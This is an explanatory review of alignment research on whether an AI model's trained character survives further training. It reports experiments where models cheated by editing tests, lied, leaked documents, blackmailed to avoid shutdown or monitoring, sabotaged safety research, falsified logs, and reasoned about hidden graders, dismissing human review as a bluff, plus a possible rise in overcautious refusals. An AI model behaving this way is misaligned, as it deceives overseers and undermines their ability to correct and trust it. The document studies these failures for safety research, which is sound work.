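The second kind of opposing training used programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating, sometimes by editing the tests. Each model trained for 50 steps and made 16,000 attempts, eight at each of the 40 tasks per step. Khursheed and colleagues measured cheating with ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no correct program can pass them. They also told the models to stop and report any flawed test, so a model that passed had gone against a direct instruction as well as its own character.

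On the shorter of the two sets of problems, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The two character-trained models also clearly learned to cheat, with one reaching 52% and the other 13%. Khursheed and colleagues draw no conclusion from the gap between those two because repeated runs of the same training varied so much.

The researchers also mixed constitution questions into the training, including some about not gaming a metric, until these made up about a quarter of the text the models produced. The models still cheated on the programming tasks as much as before.

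The questions did help on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of mostly written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note that the grader will score by counting phrases like "grateful". After training with the constitution questions mixed in, the models exploited these loopholes 24% and 26% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead. The models were taught about gaming a metric through short conversations, and the lesson protected them in tasks of the same form. Similarly, willingly leaving the shelf alone did not make the Iowa toddlers willing to tidy up.

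### What the opposing training left intact

Even after training that rewarded hacking, with nothing mixed in to counteract it, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on School of Reward Hacks. The training on disguised requests made the original model lie more on a standard test of honesty, but barely changed how often the character-trained models lied. These results suggest that training against a model's character can make it break one rule without destroying the whole character.

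Other traits held up less well:

- After the programming tasks, one character-trained model's rate of lying went from 19% to 29%, while the other's only went from 18% to 20%.
- The training on disguised requests made every model more likely to take harmful actions in simulated workplaces, such as leaking confidential documents.
- The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even after training that did not oppose it.

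It is not clear why a model would keep its taste in cheese but lose its national loyalty. The traits in a character seem to be less tightly linked than the word "character" implies, at least in a model of this size.

Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether giving a model reasons for its rules helps. One constitution only listed the rules, a second said that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The models trained on them were about equally harmful and made excuses about equally often. This contrasts with the research on children, who tended to behave better out of their parents' sight when the parents had explained how the children's actions affected others. But national loyalty is an odd reason for not helping a criminal, and a constitution with better reasons might do better. The researchers also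 ran character training only once for each constitution, which makes small differences hard to see.

The study used only one model, with 20 billion parameters, and trained small adapters instead of all its weights. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately contrived the reward for harmful answers. Half of the prompts in each step used the disguise, and the judge explicitly rewarded the behavior the constitution forbade. A developer who rewarded bad behavior by accident would probably do so less often and less consistently. The study is good evidence that a character of this kind can't withstand consistent rewards for breaking it, but weaker evidence about what happens in a normal training run.

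### When one kind of misconduct leads to others

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a narrow behavior and mostly got that behavior. In other experiments, training on one narrow kind of misconduct made models misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, after models they trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people.

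That experiment trained the model on example answers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports a similar result from reinforcement learning, using coding environments from the company's real training. As *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the findings, models that learned to hack these environments also pretended to share their developers' values, sabotaged AI safety research, and reasoned about harmful goals, though passing the coding tests required none of this.

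The blog post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* uses the persona selection model to explain why cheating on tests would make a model sabotage safety research. Pretraining text contains many good AIs and many evil ones, but hardly any that exploit a badly designed test and are otherwise decent. So when training rewards cheating, the most familiar character that fits is an evil one.

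The formula for persona selection shows how this would work. Suppose a model starts out 89% likely to play an honest character, 10% likely to play a malicious one and 1% likely to play a decent character who cheats on tests. Suppose also that the honest character cheats once in a thousand attempts and the other two cheat half the time. The second column of the table shows how rewarding one cheat changes these probabilities.

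| Character | At the start | After a cheat | After a cheat that the prompt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89% | 2% | 89% |
| Malicious | 10% | 89% | 10% |
| Decent, but cheats on tests | 1% | 9% | 1% |

The last column covers the case where the prompt says cheating is fine, so the honest character also cheats half the time. Cheating is then no evidence about which character the model is playing, so the odds don't change.

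Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiment, favors a similar explanation. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Evans thinks narrow training sometimes changes the model's idea of which character it is playing. He adds that reward hacking may be a sign of some drive for reward that isn't fully part of any persona.

Cheating does not always spread to other behavior like this. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, extreme misalignment of the kind Betley and colleagues described stayed at or below 0.5% after every training run, including the runs that taught models to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available code, and they reported some spread in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

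### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling models during training that hacking was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack, but the hacking largely stopped leading to other misconduct. Inoculation prompting corresponds to the last column of the table, and to the child in Marks and colleagues' comparison who plays a bully in a school play. The child may be applauded for the performance as much as they would be praised for real bullying, without learning to be a bully.

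Jose and Stastny tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They scored the trained models on ten measures of misalignment. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to hack without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run, while those that had learned to hack with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

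Both groups received the same reward for the same cheating, so the strength of the reward can't easily explain the difference. Similarly, in the experiment with felt-tip markers, only the expected certificate reduced children's interest in drawing. In both cases, the effect on other behavior seems to depend on what the reward implied about the act.

But the permission may only teach a model to save its misbehavior for prompts like the one from training, as if the child in the school play stopped bullying classmates but might start again on seeing a stage. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious, evil assistants. Afterward, the models behaved well under ordinary instructions but became broadly misaligned again when told that they were evil. Even an instruction to write *secure* code brought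 back some of the bad behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it behind triggers of this kind.

Another possibility is that a model that already cheats because the prompt permits it doesn't have to change much in training. A small experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, supports this idea. They trained a model to give playful, brief answers, using training prompts that asked for brevity. When later prompted without that request, the model was nearly as playful as one trained normally but had picked up almost none of the brevity. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training generally left less of it in the model afterward.

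This result also counts against the idea that the model ties everything it learns to the training prompt, since it would then have lost the playfulness too. The prompt's content evidently matters, but this may be partly because it changes how strong the training pressure has to be, so a reward's meaning and strength are not fully separate.

Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

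The experiments suggest that the amount of training largely determined whether a model learned the rewarded behavior. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, a character that forbade the behavior only delayed the learning. What the reward implied about the behavior seems to have had more influence on whether the model also learned other misconduct. This second effect may be more useful to a developer who wants to keep a model's character, because graders will always have some gaps that a model can find.

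### Approval learned from documents

An inoculation prompt has to be present during training on any task with a loophole, and a developer may not know in advance which tasks have one. It would be more convenient to teach the model beforehand that cheating on a flawed test is not evidence of bad character. In the worked example, suppose this teaching raised the probability of the decent character who cheats from 1% to 50% and lowered the honest character's by the same amount. After a rewarded cheat, the model would then be about 83% likely to be playing the decent cheat and 17% likely to be playing the malicious character.

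Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. One was a magazine-style article on how AI safety researchers had learned to love exploits. After training on these documents, the model responded to ordinary questioning as if it had accepted this view. It described hacking favorably, defended that opinion in debates and under hostile instructions, and judged its own hacks less harshly.

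Then the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The model learned to hack faster and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the highest score without the documents was 0.36. Some of this misalignment existed before the reinforcement learning, mostly in the blackmail test, but the result held when Jose and Stastny left that test out. Inoculation prompts during training still helped, though one worked unreliably on this model.

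Stronger pressure is unlikely to explain the failure. Models with and without the documents ended up hacking in nearly every attempt, and once a model hacks that often, the updates almost stop. Jose and Stastny therefore estimate that each run received about the same amount of training toward hacking, regardless of when the hacking began.

They suggest that the documents, though favorable to hacking, strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct that the model had learned in pretraining. Similarly, a child who keeps hearing that a word isn't rude may conclude that there is something rude about it.

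Documents can create a new association that later reinforcement learning acts on, if they don't have to overcome an existing one. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack had not by itself led the model to base more of its answers to ethical questions on consequences. When the model read the documents before learning to hack, it gave noticeably more answers of this kind.

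The distinction between new and existing associations is only one reading of two experiments on a single model, and Jose and Stastny say they can't identify what made the difference. Their documents also total only 200 million tokens, while a model may see trillions in pretraining. A leading developer could write far more documents and combine them with prompts that give the model permission during training. Anthropic already does something like this by training Claude on its constitution, which discusses inoculation prompting.

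The favorable opinions are troubling for anyone checking whether a character has taken hold. The model in *Shallow Beliefs* passed every interview about hacking, and only further training showed that its answers predicted little about its behavior. Kochanska's researchers sent the mother out of the room to see whether children would still follow the rule about the shelf, rather than relying on asking them whether they agreed with it.

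## Experiments on whether character survives further training

Few developers deliberately reward harmful answers. Most reinforcement learning rewards things like correct proofs and working programs, which have little to do with a model's character, and some rewards good behavior. Such training could still erode that character, either because later updates overwrite it or because a small part of the training data happens to conflict with it.

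### Documents about good and bad AIs

Developers can try to shape a model's character early through midtraining, which is extra training on chosen documents between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs faced a temptation and behaved well, trained another on 230,000 in which they behaved badly, and gave the third no midtraining. Each set included mock news articles and film plots and totaled about 340 million tokens.

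All three versions then went through the same reasoning training, which did not reward safe behavior. It consisted of supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

The documents still had some effect on multiple-choice questions about AIs in similar situations. The version trained on documents about good AIs scored best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored worst, though the gap was smaller than in an earlier study that used the same documents. In open-ended chat, these two versions scored about the same on five of seven tests. On the other two, the version trained on good AIs was less willing to blackmail someone, but the version trained on bad AIs scored better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks, the three versions did not differ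 significantly on average.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use documents to give a model a lasting character, because hundreds of millions of tokens had almost no remaining effect outside their own subject. But scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, even though it rewarded only right answers. If outcome-based training steadily worsened behavior, most of these scores should have fallen. The version trained on documents about bad AIs also ended up behaving about as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs, so whatever weakened the good influence seems to have weakened the bad one too.

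Neither interpretation is well established. The documents may never have had much influence on how the models behaved in chat, in which case later training had little influence to remove. On the multiple-choice questions, where the documents clearly did affect the answers, the model trained on documents about good AIs kept its score or lost only a little during reinforcement learning.

The rising chat scores are also ambiguous. As a model's reasoning improves, it may get better at working out what a rule requires, or at noticing that it is being tested. OpenAI raises a similar concern that the documents might have made the models more aware of evaluations without improving their behavior. Both document-trained versions scored at least as well in chat as the version that had seen no documents, which suggests that the documents' subject mattered more than their lesson.

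### How little conflicting data it takes

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a tiny part of the later training conflicts with the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training was not designed to create such a conflict. The experiment used an invented world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter that shares the work fairly among qualified crews, or it can choose the cheapest crew.

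The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples of crew assignments. In every example, the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task without favoring either the charter or low cost. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

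Next they repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The effect was weaker in reverse. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and replacing 2% of its examples with charter-following ones lowered this to 46%.

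2% of the examples could outweigh the other 98% because the others gave no evidence about which motive was right. The formula for persona selection shows how this works. Suppose the model is 90% likely to play a charter-following dispatcher and 10% likely to play a profit-seeking one. An example that both dispatchers would handle identically leaves these odds at 9 to 1, however many times the model sees it. Suppose also that, when the motives conflict, the profit-seeker takes the cheap crew 90% of the time and the charter-follower does so 10% of the time. One example of a dispatcher taking the cheap crew then makes the odds even, and a second makes the profit-seeker nine times as likely as the charter-follower. Real training moves in small steps and would need more examples than that, but 164 could well be enough.

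Graders that are 98% free of loopholes might therefore protect a developer less than one would expect. If an honest model and a cheating one behave differently only on the remaining 2% of tasks, only those tasks help determine which one the developer gets. The comparison is imperfect because the model in this experiment was given conflicting examples to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning it would first have to try the cheat.

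The altered model retained its knowledge of the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that actually followed them. As in Jose and Stastny's study, interviews about the model's values would have missed the change. The altered model followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive, whereas the original had followed it fairly consistently despite the extra cost.

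Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in place of the worked examples, this time with a Gemma model. Both motives again led to the same correct answer, so the reward favored neither. With worked examples, the charter documents made the model choose the charter's crew about 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model did. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason before answering, the documents had a moderate effect before training, which shrank slightly over 256 training steps. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

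A neutral reward does not guarantee a neutral result. Finding the lowest price is much easier than applying a charter with several clauses and tie-breaking rules, and training may have favored the simpler way to get the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expected something like this when they listed speed among the advantages of narrow habits.

The setting is deliberately simple, and the researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once. A made-up charter for shipping crews is also a minimal form of character, because nothing else the model had learned supported it. Honesty, by contrast, is connected to much of what a model learns in pretraining.

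### Training on unrelated tasks

Training unrelated to a character can still weaken it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) examined two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had taught to see the world through a philosophy of impermanence. This teaching made the model less likely to misbehave for its own sake in simulated scenarios that tested whether it would commit murder or smuggle out data. One version learned the philosophy only from example answers, while the other was first midtrained on documents about it.

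De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on ordinary instructions and answers that had nothing to do with the philosophy. Misbehavior rose in both. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen model, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. For example, if the earlier training had cut misbehavior from 50% to 10% in both versions, these losses would raise it to about 45% without midtraining and 26% with it.

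The documents made the character more durable in this experiment but gave little protection in the shipping experiment. These results are compatible because the further training here used data unrelated to the documents, while the shipping experiment used data that contradicted them. But the figures of 88% and 39% come from a single training run for each version.

The later training may also have pulled both versions back toward the original model, because Qwen itself had written the answers, without the philosophy. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed such answers into the character training from the beginning, the model kept both its good behavior and its score on a science test. When they added the answers only afterward, the science score recovered but the good behavior declined.

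All of this training was supervised, and the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning usually disturbs a model less. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh et al., 2026) directly compared how the two affect a model's ability to stay in character. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school mathematics, using either example solutions or a reward for correct answers, and then measured how consistently the model played roles assigned in a prompt.

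| Training | Role consistency |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 3.19 |
| Example solutions | 2.53 |
| Reward for correct answers | 3.06 |
| Reward for correct answers, with roles assigned during training | 3.41 |

Reinforcement learning reduced consistency slightly, and much less than training on example solutions did. In a less controlled comparison, a model judged how two released models solved problems when told to act like a kindergartener. It preferred Llama 3.1 8B in 50% of cases and Qwen3-32B, whose developers had used heavy reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in 33%. The models differ in many other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the gap.

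Oh and colleagues explain the loss of character as a side effect of selecting for success. Training increases the share of each style of answer by a factor of:

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ

Here β is the weight on the KL penalty, as before, and μ is how often the original model gets the problem right when it answers in that style. Suppose it solves a problem 40% of the time when talking like a kindergartener and 80% of the time when writing like a textbook. With β = 0.2, the factors are about 60 and 119, so the textbook style becomes about twice as common relative to the childish one, while a style that never succeeds almost disappears. Lowering β further hardly changes the balance between the textbook and childish styles, because the ratio of their factors can't exceed the ratio of their success rates.

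If traits such as honesty work like styles, a trait that slightly lowers the pass rate should become slightly less common, and one that makes passing impossible should disappear. This result is idealized. In Geodesic's step-by-step simulations, which had no penalty, a small advantage could keep growing.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. The reward in that run still depended only on the answer, but each prompt also assigned the model a role. Training selected for correct answers given in character, and the model became better at staying in character. A developer might similarly protect a model's character by keeping it active during training on mathematics and code. However, this experiment tested only whether the model could play an assigned role, which is different from having its own values.

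Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models provide a more direct test. Two of these models almost always chose American companies before ordinary coding training, which did not reward cheating, but did so only 59.5% and 77% of the time afterwards. However, they took harmful actions no more often than before. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improved models' reasoning while preserving or improving their safety on five benchmarks of adversarial requests. An arbitrary preference may be easier to lose than a habit of refusing to help with crimes, which the original developers had trained into these models much more extensively.

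### When good behavior lasted

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude 4 models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. The researchers first considered whether flawed rewards had taught the models to do this. They concluded that the behavior came mostly from pretraining, and that safety training had failed to remove it because that training was almost entirely ordinary chat. They reached this conclusion partly because even their baseline model became better behaved during reinforcement learning.

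Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, worked just as well. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they did not describe blackmail scenarios.

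To test whether such gains would last, the researchers put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The baseline had previously received only general training. The other three had also been trained on documents about the constitution, and two of these had further training, one on harmless behavior and the other on questions about Claude's values. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning, both in avoiding misconduct and in actively doing good.

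This is evidence that a character can survive many updates, but the reinforcement learning used tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so one would expect a harmless character to do well. Kutasov and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

The rewards used in later training may explain why Anthropic's documents had lasting effects and OpenAI's did not. After training on the documents, OpenAI trained its model on mathematics and code, while Anthropic used training that further encouraged the behavior its documents described. The content of the documents may also matter, since OpenAI's were about AIs in general, whereas many of Anthropic's were about Claude and explained the principles behind its behavior. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic's largest collections were about the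 same size as OpenAI's. Nobody has tested which difference matters by swapping the documents or the rewards.

In a later Anthropic project, AI agents designed fixes for alignment failures. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Schoen and colleagues tested something similar in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and then continued with reinforcement learning to improve the models' capabilities. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary, the later training only slightly weakened the effects of the anti-scheming training. This is better evidence that trained behavior persists than a run that rewards harmlessness, because the later rewards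 had a different purpose from the anti-scheming training.

But the model also reasoned more about grading as this training continued, a tendency that researchers have since examined in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions could stay low because a model still objects to them, or because it increasingly suspects that somebody is scoring it.

### Rewarding good traits during training

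In most of the studies above, the model had its character before the further training began. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, instead made character part of the reinforcement learning. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and had a model generate realistic conversations that would test those traits. In one kind of conversation, an honest answer required correcting an unsupported medical claim, and in another, good planning meant rolling out a risky software update in stages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply.

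The researchers, who work at OpenAI, replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one that started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mix.

The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had designed or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. On tests of science, mathematics, coding and following instructions, it did at least as well as the model without the added conversations.

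The benefits extended well beyond the subjects of the conversations. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model also became more honest in its reasoning and less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. In the gpt-oss-20b experiments, by contrast, questions about the constitution did not reduce cheating on programming tasks, but there the researchers deliberately rewarded the cheating. OpenAI's model was also probably much larger, and a few lessons may generalize further in a model that already connects honesty in medicine with honesty in code.

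In another run, the researchers kept the same conversations but scored the replies for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model scored for good traits improved on seven. So the improvement depended on what was rewarded, not on the conversations alone, much as inoculation prompting changed what models learned from cheating by changing what the cheating implied.

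Some of the improvement may reflect caution. The model trained on good traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among requests that both models answered, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations drawn from real use, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. These prompts look less like tests, so it is less likely that the model behaved well only because it was being tested.

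### Resistance to being made worse

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the good behavior, first with prompts that told the models to play a bad doctor who gives misleading advice. The comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on good traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful medical advice, so training on good traits had not made the model less responsive to prompts in general.

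A harder test was to train the models on bad medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far their scores fell afterward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model with no reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health conversations with clinicians | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
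| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model trained on good traits. In terms of the persona selection model, training on bad advice changed the other model's persona, while the model trained on good traits mostly learned to be a bad source of medical information.

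Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in this comparison. The model in the first column had received no reinforcement learning, while the other had received a full run in which 95% of the data was the standard mix. The greater resistance could come from the 5% that rewarded good traits, or from reinforcement learning in general. Giving the same bad medical advice to a model trained only on the standard mix would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers did use such a model in the test with prompts, so the resistance to bad prompts is easier to credit to the trait training.

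Either explanation is a problem for the view that strong optimization always weakens a character. If the traits were responsible, reinforcement learning strengthened a character that its reward favored. If the standard mix was responsible, a large amount of training on ordinary tasks made good behavior harder to dislodge, which would be even more surprising. OpenAI's experiment with documents gives the second explanation some support, since most alignment scores in that experiment rose without any reward for good behavior.

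The study does not show how a character would hold up under a long run of reinforcement learning after the trait training. The model learned good traits and ordinary tasks at the same time, and according to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, it had no earlier training on documents meant to give it those traits. The harmful training was supervised, so the model was trained on bad advice that somebody else had written and had no chance to discover for itself that cheating is rewarded.

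A developer might reasonably reward good traits throughout training instead of instilling them only once. Human socialization is somewhat similar, since friends and colleagues keep praising honesty long after childhood. But the same kind of reward could strengthen a bad character just as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that developers could lock in a harmful persona. A model that had learned to cheat over a long training run might resist correction as firmly as their model resisted training on bad medical advice.

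## Studies of checkpoints from frontier training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, or rewards that researchers had devised for the experiment. Developers save copies of a model from different points in its training, called checkpoints, which they can use to find out when a habit appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies of checkpoints from the runs that produced their leading models.

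OpenAI's o3 is the best-studied case. Part of its reinforcement learning rewarded only capability and came before any training for safety or alignment. This part of the run can show whether such training on its own favors a model that pursues reward, but not whether reinforcement learning erodes a good character, because OpenAI had not yet trained the model to behave well.

### Talk of graders and hidden tests

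Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed o3 through this part of its training. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. The paper uses the word for a model's reasoning about how somebody might score or monitor it, when the reasoning goes beyond what the scenario mentions. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is incorrect, so a model might recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

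In one test, the model privately fills in a survey that will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny those powers if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one attempt, the model reasoned that it could lie because the board had no way to check the copy. It then considered the risk that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

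Over this part of the training, the model went from saying it was in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests to saying so in 20.6%. It never said this on tests of engineering ability. But metagaming in the broader sense, which includes guessing at hidden tests and scoring rules, increased on both kinds of test. The training tasks did not include alignment tests, so the model must have carried the habit over from other tasks.

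In a test about falsifying safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. So the increase isn't explained by longer reasoning giving the model more chances to mention graders. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about tests, but it got no better at telling them from real use when researchers asked it afterward.

The model's talk of evaluation also depended on the stated consequences of its score. In a question-answering test, this talk increased over training when the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not when they told it that scoring below the threshold would.

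Some of this reasoning was hard to recognize because the model came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be scoring it. It used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything to do with safety tests, and mentioned Redwood more often than OpenAI. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only by reading many transcripts, so a search for words like "reward" would have missed some of the metagaming.

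### Little hacking and no villain

Misaligned behavior did not reliably increase with metagaming. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it started. In many of the other alignment tests, it either rose or stayed about as high as before. These rates are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, because researchers designed the tests to encourage misaligned actions.

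Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tested for the villainous character that appears in experiments on emergent misalignment. They gave the model some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used and found no misaligned behavior or reasoning. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across all of o3's training environments during this period.

The persona selection model can explain why no malicious persona emerged. If the trained model hardly ever succeeded in cheating, the updates contained little evidence that it was playing a malicious character. It is less clear why a persona would start to reason about being observed and graded, since few characters in books or on web pages do so. Some theories of what strong training selects for predict this reasoning, because thinking about the grader can help on almost any task. It can help without cheating, for example when a model that expects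 hidden tests writes more careful code.

### What safety training changed

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. In a test where the model could falsely claim to have solved an impossible programming task, the rate of metagaming fell only slightly after this training, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The rate changed much more in two other tests, rising in one and falling in the other.

| Test | Measure | Before safety training | Released o3 |
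|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions badly on purpose | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The model may have stopped falsifying logs because it now objects to doing so, which would be a success. Or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders while still acting on them. In that case, its honesty would depend on believing that somebody was checking, and it might falsify logs on a system that it thought kept no records. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explanation was right.

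Safety training might leave metagaming in place because a model can pass by working out what the safety tests reward. If it guesses wrong and scores low, adjusting the guess may be easier than acquiring a new reason to behave well. Doing safety training first might not solve this, because models that had already been through it also reasoned more about rewards during further capability training.

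Metagaming seems to be rare when people use OpenAI's models for real work. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. None of the confirmed cases showed any awareness by the model that it was in real use.

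### A hint about the score

In many of these tests, the model might have been reasoning about whether the scenario was real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an attempt to rule out that possibility. The researchers asked o3 checkpoints for a number and added a tag to the prompt hinting, contrary to the instructions, that odd numbers would be rewarded. They counted how often the model followed the hint.

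The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It ignored the hint when the tag described a cost or a loss instead of a reward, so it was not simply obeying any stray text. It followed the hint even when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language notoriously hard to read. The model worked out what the code meant by reasoning alone.

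Telling the late checkpoint that following the hint would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to didn't completely stop it, and neither did telling it that auditors would almost certainly check its answer. When the researchers told it that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff because there was too much data for anyone to review.

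The setup is artificial, since real users don't attach scoring rules to their requests. A model could also recognize that it is being tested. In similar tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, one model chose to side with users, as the developers wanted, but for the wrong reason. It reasoned that graders would reward that answer.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this problem by changing what the model believed about its grader before the test. They trained the model on documents they had written about what OpenAI's automated graders supposedly reward, in the style of pretraining text such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described only what graders and others prefer and never showed an AI acting on those preferences,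 so the model had no behavior to copy.

The beliefs mostly concerned harmless matters of programming style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or a more compact expression called a comprehension. If the model learns that graders like comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like them.

This problem spoiled an early version of the method. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them.

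The researchers therefore gave each model two conflicting beliefs. One copy learned that graders prefer comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when graders prefer them − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them

The table shows how this would work for three imaginary models. All of the rates are invented.

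| Imaginary model | Graders prefer comprehensions, users prefer loops | Users prefer comprehensions, graders prefer loops | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sides with graders | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly sides with users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The third model tends to use comprehensions, but this raises both rates equally, so it doesn't change the gap between them. A gap of zero could also come from a model that gives graders and users equal weight, because the method measures only which has more influence.

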